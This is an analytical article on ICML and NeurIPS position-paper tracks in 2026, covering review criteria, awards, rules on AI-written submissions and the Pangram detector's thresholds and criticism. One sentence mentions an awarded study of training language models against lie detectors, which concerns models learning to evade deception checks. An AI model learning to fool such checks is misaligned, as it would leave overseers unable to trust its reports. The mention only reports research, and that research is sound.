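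Schaeffer and colleagues give several examples of disputed work, including two winners of ICML's outstanding paper award. The 2022 winner claimed that a method of condensing datasets could protect privacy. Critics replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result being proved. The 2023 winner presented a new optimisation method, but Francesco Orabona argued that its core contribution was eight years old.

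Orabona also co-wrote the proposal, and several of the other examples come from critiques by his co-authors. They have faced the difficulties themselves, but they would also be well placed to publish in the new track. They acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce.

They considered improving peer review instead, but thought it impractical. Reviewers are unpaid, have only a few weeks, and are too few for the number of submissions. A critic who spends months on one published paper can find errors that a reviewer would miss. The proposed track would use the conference's existing timetable and probably begin with a pilot. Researchers could take part in reviewing critiques of their papers, and could also submit critiques of their own work. The track would cover more than failed replications, because a result can be correct while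 the conclusions drawn from it are misleading.

The shortage of reviewers is a problem for this proposal too, since reviewers would have to check the critiques. That could take more work than reviewing a position paper, because a wrong refutation could damage the reputation of someone whose research was sound. Reviewers for the new track would therefore need to decide whether the critic is right, a judgment that position tracks deliberately don't require.

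## Stricter rules and AI-written submissions, 2026

ICML and NeurIPS set stricter rules for position papers in 2026. ICML asked for positions that opponents could test, and for practical steps towards carrying them out. NeurIPS rewrote most of the call it had borrowed from ICML, and required authors to do most of the writing themselves. Its chairs then ran the 969 submissions through an AI detector, desk-rejected 178 and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule.

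### The two calls

In its 2026 call, ICML said that a position must be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". "Falsifiable" is an odd word for a claim about what people should do, because observations alone cannot refute a recommendation. ICML probably meant that observations could refute the factual claims behind it. In one paper accepted for 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argue that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. They fitted an S-shaped curve to data from the evaluation group METR and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. Later data could count against that finding. It is harder to say what would count against another accepted paper's claim that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control.

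ICML also added an eighth review criterion, a call to action that makes clear who needs to do what. Reviewers could easily have overlooked it, because the review form has ratings for five other criteria and a yes-or-no question about the alternative views section, but no rating for the call to action. The form's overall scale now runs from 1 to 6 and has only labels such as "Accept" and "Borderline reject". The 2024 scale had descriptions that tied high scores to the importance of the issue. Dropping them removes one way for reviewers' opinions to affect the score, but leaves each reviewer to decide what a strong position paper is.

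NeurIPS replaced ICML's criteria with four of its own, asking authors to take a position they could summarise in fewer than three sentences, show why some part of the community should care about it, argue for it well, and invite discussion and refutation. The chairs put more weight on the quality of the argument than in 2025, and less on whether the paper would get people talking. An urgent topic did not make up for a weak argument, and claims about machine learning systems needed support from technical research. The alternative views section remained optional, which is odd because how a paper handles the best objection is one of the clearest signs of how good its argument is.

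The 2026 NeurIPS call was much clearer about semi-technical papers. Authors had to explain in up to 250 words why their paper belonged in the position track. NeurIPS planned to use these explanations to screen papers and to refine the criteria in later years. The chairs could reject papers that clearly fitted another track, and literature reviews were ineligible.

The chairs recruited reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks, hoping to bring in more technical expertise and keep people from being assigned two full reviewing loads. After about a third of reviewers failed to respond in 2025, NeurIPS also applied its penalties across tracks. Someone who reviewed a position paper late could have to wait for the reviews of their own main-track paper.

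| Element | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper deadline | 28 January | 6 May |
| Review criteria | Eight | Four |
| Alternative views section | Compulsory | Encouraged |
| Call to action | A review criterion | No mention |
| Explanation of why the paper suits the track | No rule | Compulsory |
| Author-reviewer discussion | Three rounds of up to 5,000 characters | 27 July to 3 August |
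| AI-written text | Allowed, but authors answer for it | Only copy-editing and similar minor changes |

### ICML's accepted papers and awards

ICML discouraged "technical papers that have a minor persuasive element", but it seems to have accepted a few. Lele Cao's paper proposes a set of metrics for how hard a game world is to predict, and recommends that researchers report them as standard. Ali Kayyam's paper reports experiments on whether image recognition models rely on shape or texture. Its title, "Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks", doesn't state a position, so ICML was still enforcing its title rule loosely.

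Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won the award for outstanding position paper for "The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit". Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave according to chosen values. Ball and Hackemann argue that authorities can misuse the same methods for censorship, and they propose ways to reduce the risk.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explained the choice in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*. They said the paper challenged some researchers' "comfortable assumption" that they are a force for good, and praised its real-world evidence and its scope, which covers all authorities rather than one country or company. The charge is less worrying if censors have little need for this research, since a government can also filter a chatbot's output or ban the chatbot. The organisers also gave a main-track honourable mention to a study of training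 language models against lie detectors, which they called useful for alignment.

Li Qiwei and colleagues received the honourable mention for position papers. They argue that deepfake research neglects the harm done by AI-generated intimate images of people who did not consent, and list research that would address it. Both prizewinners therefore wanted researchers to change their own work. In 2025, by contrast, one of the two winning papers made demands that only legislators could meet.

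The position paper track's two co-chairs, Dale Schuurmans and Jerry Zhu, chose its awards. They separately read all the papers that area chairs had nominated and ranked them almost identically. They praised both awarded papers for considering alternative positions and for their practical calls to action. For the main track's awards, a committee of 11 considered a shortlist of 22 papers.

### Who may write with AI

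ICML let authors use AI to help with research and writing, but held them responsible for the result and treated low-quality AI-generated content as possible misconduct. The NeurIPS position track, whose policy differed from the main track's, allowed AI in the research behind a paper but required authors to write the paper substantially themselves. They also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

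*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) gives the chairs' reasons and the results of the screening. The chairs wrote that AI-generated text is often "slick" but can depart from what the authors meant, so reviewers have to do checking that the authors should have done. Such text also makes it unclear who deserves credit for the ideas. This matters more for a position paper than for most research, because the argument is the contribution and there may be no experiment or proof to check separately.

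ICML cracked down on reviewers, banning AI from all position paper reviewing and from part of main track reviewing. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (ICML, 2026) reports that the organisers caught 506 reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to. They rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewer was one of the 506. They did not use general AI-text detectors, and a person verified every case. Probably few of the rejected papers were position papers, since position paper authors did not have to supply a reviewer.

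Many more reviewers probably broke the ban. In an anonymous survey of 1,486 ICML reviewers, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). This supports the NeurIPS chairs' view that they couldn't rely on declarations alone. Dudík also reports an experiment that randomly assigned some main-track papers and reviewers to either the ban or a policy that allowed limited help from AI. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, though widespread rule-breaking in both groups would have made any effect harder to detect.

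FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, has since moved in the opposite direction from NeurIPS. It banned AI-generated text in 2026, but in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced that authors could use it if they disclosed it and took full responsibility for the work.

### How NeurIPS looked for AI-written papers

The NeurIPS chairs used a commercial detector called Pangram. It divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags those with a probability above 0.75. The percentage of flagged windows is the paper's Pangram AI score. A score of 100% means that Pangram flagged every window, but the paper may still contain words that AI did not write.

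Of the 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high, so they ran Pangram on papers from the previous year, from the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, and from FAccT, whose papers are similar in style to many position papers.

| Papers | Score of 100% | Score of 90% or more | Score of 50% or more | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 159 |
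| FAccT 2025 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 204 |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| NeurIPS position track 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| NeurIPS position track 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |

(The chairs gave the number of 2026 submissions as 969 in their text and 971 in their table.)

The 2022 FAccT papers are the most useful comparison because they predate ChatGPT. Pangram gave none of them a score of 50% or more. With only 159 papers, though, the true rate at which it wrongly flags human-written papers could still be almost 2%, or up to about 18 papers if people had written all 969 submissions. Earlier audits of Pangram had found an error rate below 0.1%, which would mean at most about one paper. FAccT's low scores in 2025 are less informative because they are for accepted papers, while the NeurIPS figures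 are for submissions.

The datasets track shows that AI writing was spreading well beyond position papers, but it was still much more common in the position track, perhaps because a language model can write an argument without running an experiment. AI writing may also account for the position track's growth. Based on the table's percentages, the number of papers that read as mostly human-written (those scoring below 50%) fell from about 383 in 2025 to about 286 in 2026, even though total submissions rose by almost half, from 657 to 969. arXiv's rule did not produce a surge of papers written without AI. Some of the same authors may have started using AI to write.

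### Smaller windows and small tests

A 300-word window could contain one AI-written paragraph and two human ones, and Pangram might flag the whole window. The chairs therefore tried windows of about 100 and 50 words, which locate AI text more precisely but give the detector less text to analyze.

The chairs tested different window lengths on 10 position papers generated by ChatGPT. The average score was 100% with the default windows, 91% with 100-word windows and 61.8% with 50-word windows. The chairs chose 100-word windows, which cut the proportion of real submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. This setting also missed some AI-written papers, since 3 of the 10 generated papers scored below 90%.

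Next, the chairs took a 100-word passage from each of 10 FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permissible edits, such as proofreading, but flagged text produced in clearly forbidden ways, such as having AI write a passage from a one-sentence plan. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage partly written by a human, Pangram never flagged the result if AI had written 20% or less of it.

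Ten passages are too few to estimate an error rate. Even with no mistakes in 10 passages, the true rate could be as high as about 26%. A few random errors would not get a paper rejected, because Pangram has to flag most of the paper's windows. The greater risk is to an author whose natural style resembles AI writing throughout, because the detector would repeat the same mistake across the paper.

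### One paper and the thresholds

The chairs combined the scores with other evidence, including the authors' own declarations.

| Pangram AI score | Other condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Desk rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another desk rejection, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one scoring this high | Desk rejection | 79 |
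| 50% or more | Authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | Desk rejection | 22 |
| 80% to just under 90% | None | Evidence required | 123 |

If 12.7% of submissions scored 90% or more, that is about 123 papers, but the table lists only 77 in that row. The others may be in the rows with extra conditions, although the chairs did not explain the difference.

Suppose two people submit a 5,000-word paper and declare that they used AI for copy-editing. Neither has another submission. Pangram divides the paper into 50 windows of 100 words. If it flags 39 windows, the score is 78% and the paper goes to reviewers. If it flags 42, the score is 84% and the chairs ask for evidence. If it flags 45, the score is 90% and the chairs reject the paper.

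At 84%, the chairs would reject the paper outright if they had also desk-rejected another paper by one of its authors. At 78%, they would reject it if the authors had declared that they used no AI.

That last outcome is the hardest to defend. Someone who wrote every word unaided would declare no AI use. If Pangram wrongly flagged half the paper, that truthful answer would get it rejected, while a paper with the same score whose author declared copy-editing would get a review. The rule is reasonable only if Pangram almost never makes such a large mistake. The FAccT 2022 results suggest that it rarely does, but the chairs reported those results for the default windows, not the 100-word windows they used for the decisions.

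### Appeals and criticism

The 178 rejections were not open to appeal "under standard circumstances". For the other 123 papers, authors had until 15 June to provide a version history identifying a draft from before they used AI, one from just after the most substantial AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits. Authors who had not used AI, or had kept no old drafts, would have struggled to provide this history, although the chairs said they might consider well-motivated equivalents.

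The chairs acknowledged that careful and careless users of AI often look the same from outside. They argued that authors who use AI heavily should keep records, because the research community should not be responsible for telling the two apart. This is a good reason to ask authors for evidence, since they know how they wrote their papers and reviewers don't, but a weaker reason to reject 178 papers without asking, because most of those authors had no chance to show their records.

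Two widely repeated criticisms come from posts by individual researchers. PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* summarises a Reddit post by a rejected author, who objected that a proprietary detector not calibrated for this use could produce false positives. The author ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. *NeurIPS 2026 Used an AI Detector to Reject Papers Without Validating It* attributes similar criticism to a LinkedIn post by S. Berezin, but reports that a rejected paper got the 69% score. PulseAugur's version is closer to the Reddit post, so the score was probably for a chair's paper.

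Even so, a score of 69% would not have led to rejection if the authors had declared some use of AI. As the Reddit author acknowledged, the scores also don't show who wrote the chairs' papers, so they can't be used to measure how often Pangram is wrong.

Berezin's complaint that nobody had validated the detector on academic machine learning writing is overstated. The chairs had tested it on FAccT papers, and Pangram, which makes it, reports no false positives on ICLR and NeurIPS papers from before 2022. Pangram has an interest in that result, but anyone with access to the detector could repeat the test. The critics are right that the error rate on the 2026 submissions is unknown. The chairs could have estimated it by asking a random sample of the 178 for their version histories.

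### The same detector at a workshop

The chairs of an ICML 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, later used Pangram in much the same way. The workshop received 801 submissions, up from 320 seven months earlier. The chairs used the detector to flag papers for a person to read, and also checked for invented references. They desk-rejected 59 papers, all for incomprehensible abstracts or egregious fabricated citations.

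More than 90% of the spotlight papers had fewer than a quarter of their windows flagged, and heavily AI-written papers were much less likely to be accepted. This gives the NeurIPS chairs some support, although reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like AI. But 17% of the workshop's reviews were also flagged in full. Among 24 heavily AI-written papers that received both kinds of review, scores were on average 1.38 points higher in reviews that read as AI-generated than in those that didn't. Banning AI from reviewing may therefore be as important as screening submissions for keeping out poor AI-written papers.

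### Missing figures and plans for 2027

ICML accepted 6,352 of more than 24,000 submissions across the conference in 2026, according to *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (陈, 2026). ICML lists the accepted position papers individually but does not seem to have published how many it received or accepted.

NeurIPS was due to announce its decisions on 24 September. As of early December, the number of accepted position papers and the results of the appeals appear to be unpublished. If all 123 authors failed to provide evidence, 668 papers would have remained before any other desk rejections, compared with 496 viable papers in 2025. The chairs had said they wanted acceptance rates more consistent with other tracks, which would mean accepting far more than the 2025 rate of about 8%.

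ICML has released its main call for 2027, with papers due on 22 January. It does not appear to have published a call for position papers or announced that the track is ending. It is too early to conclude much from this, because ICML did not publish the track's first two calls until later in December.
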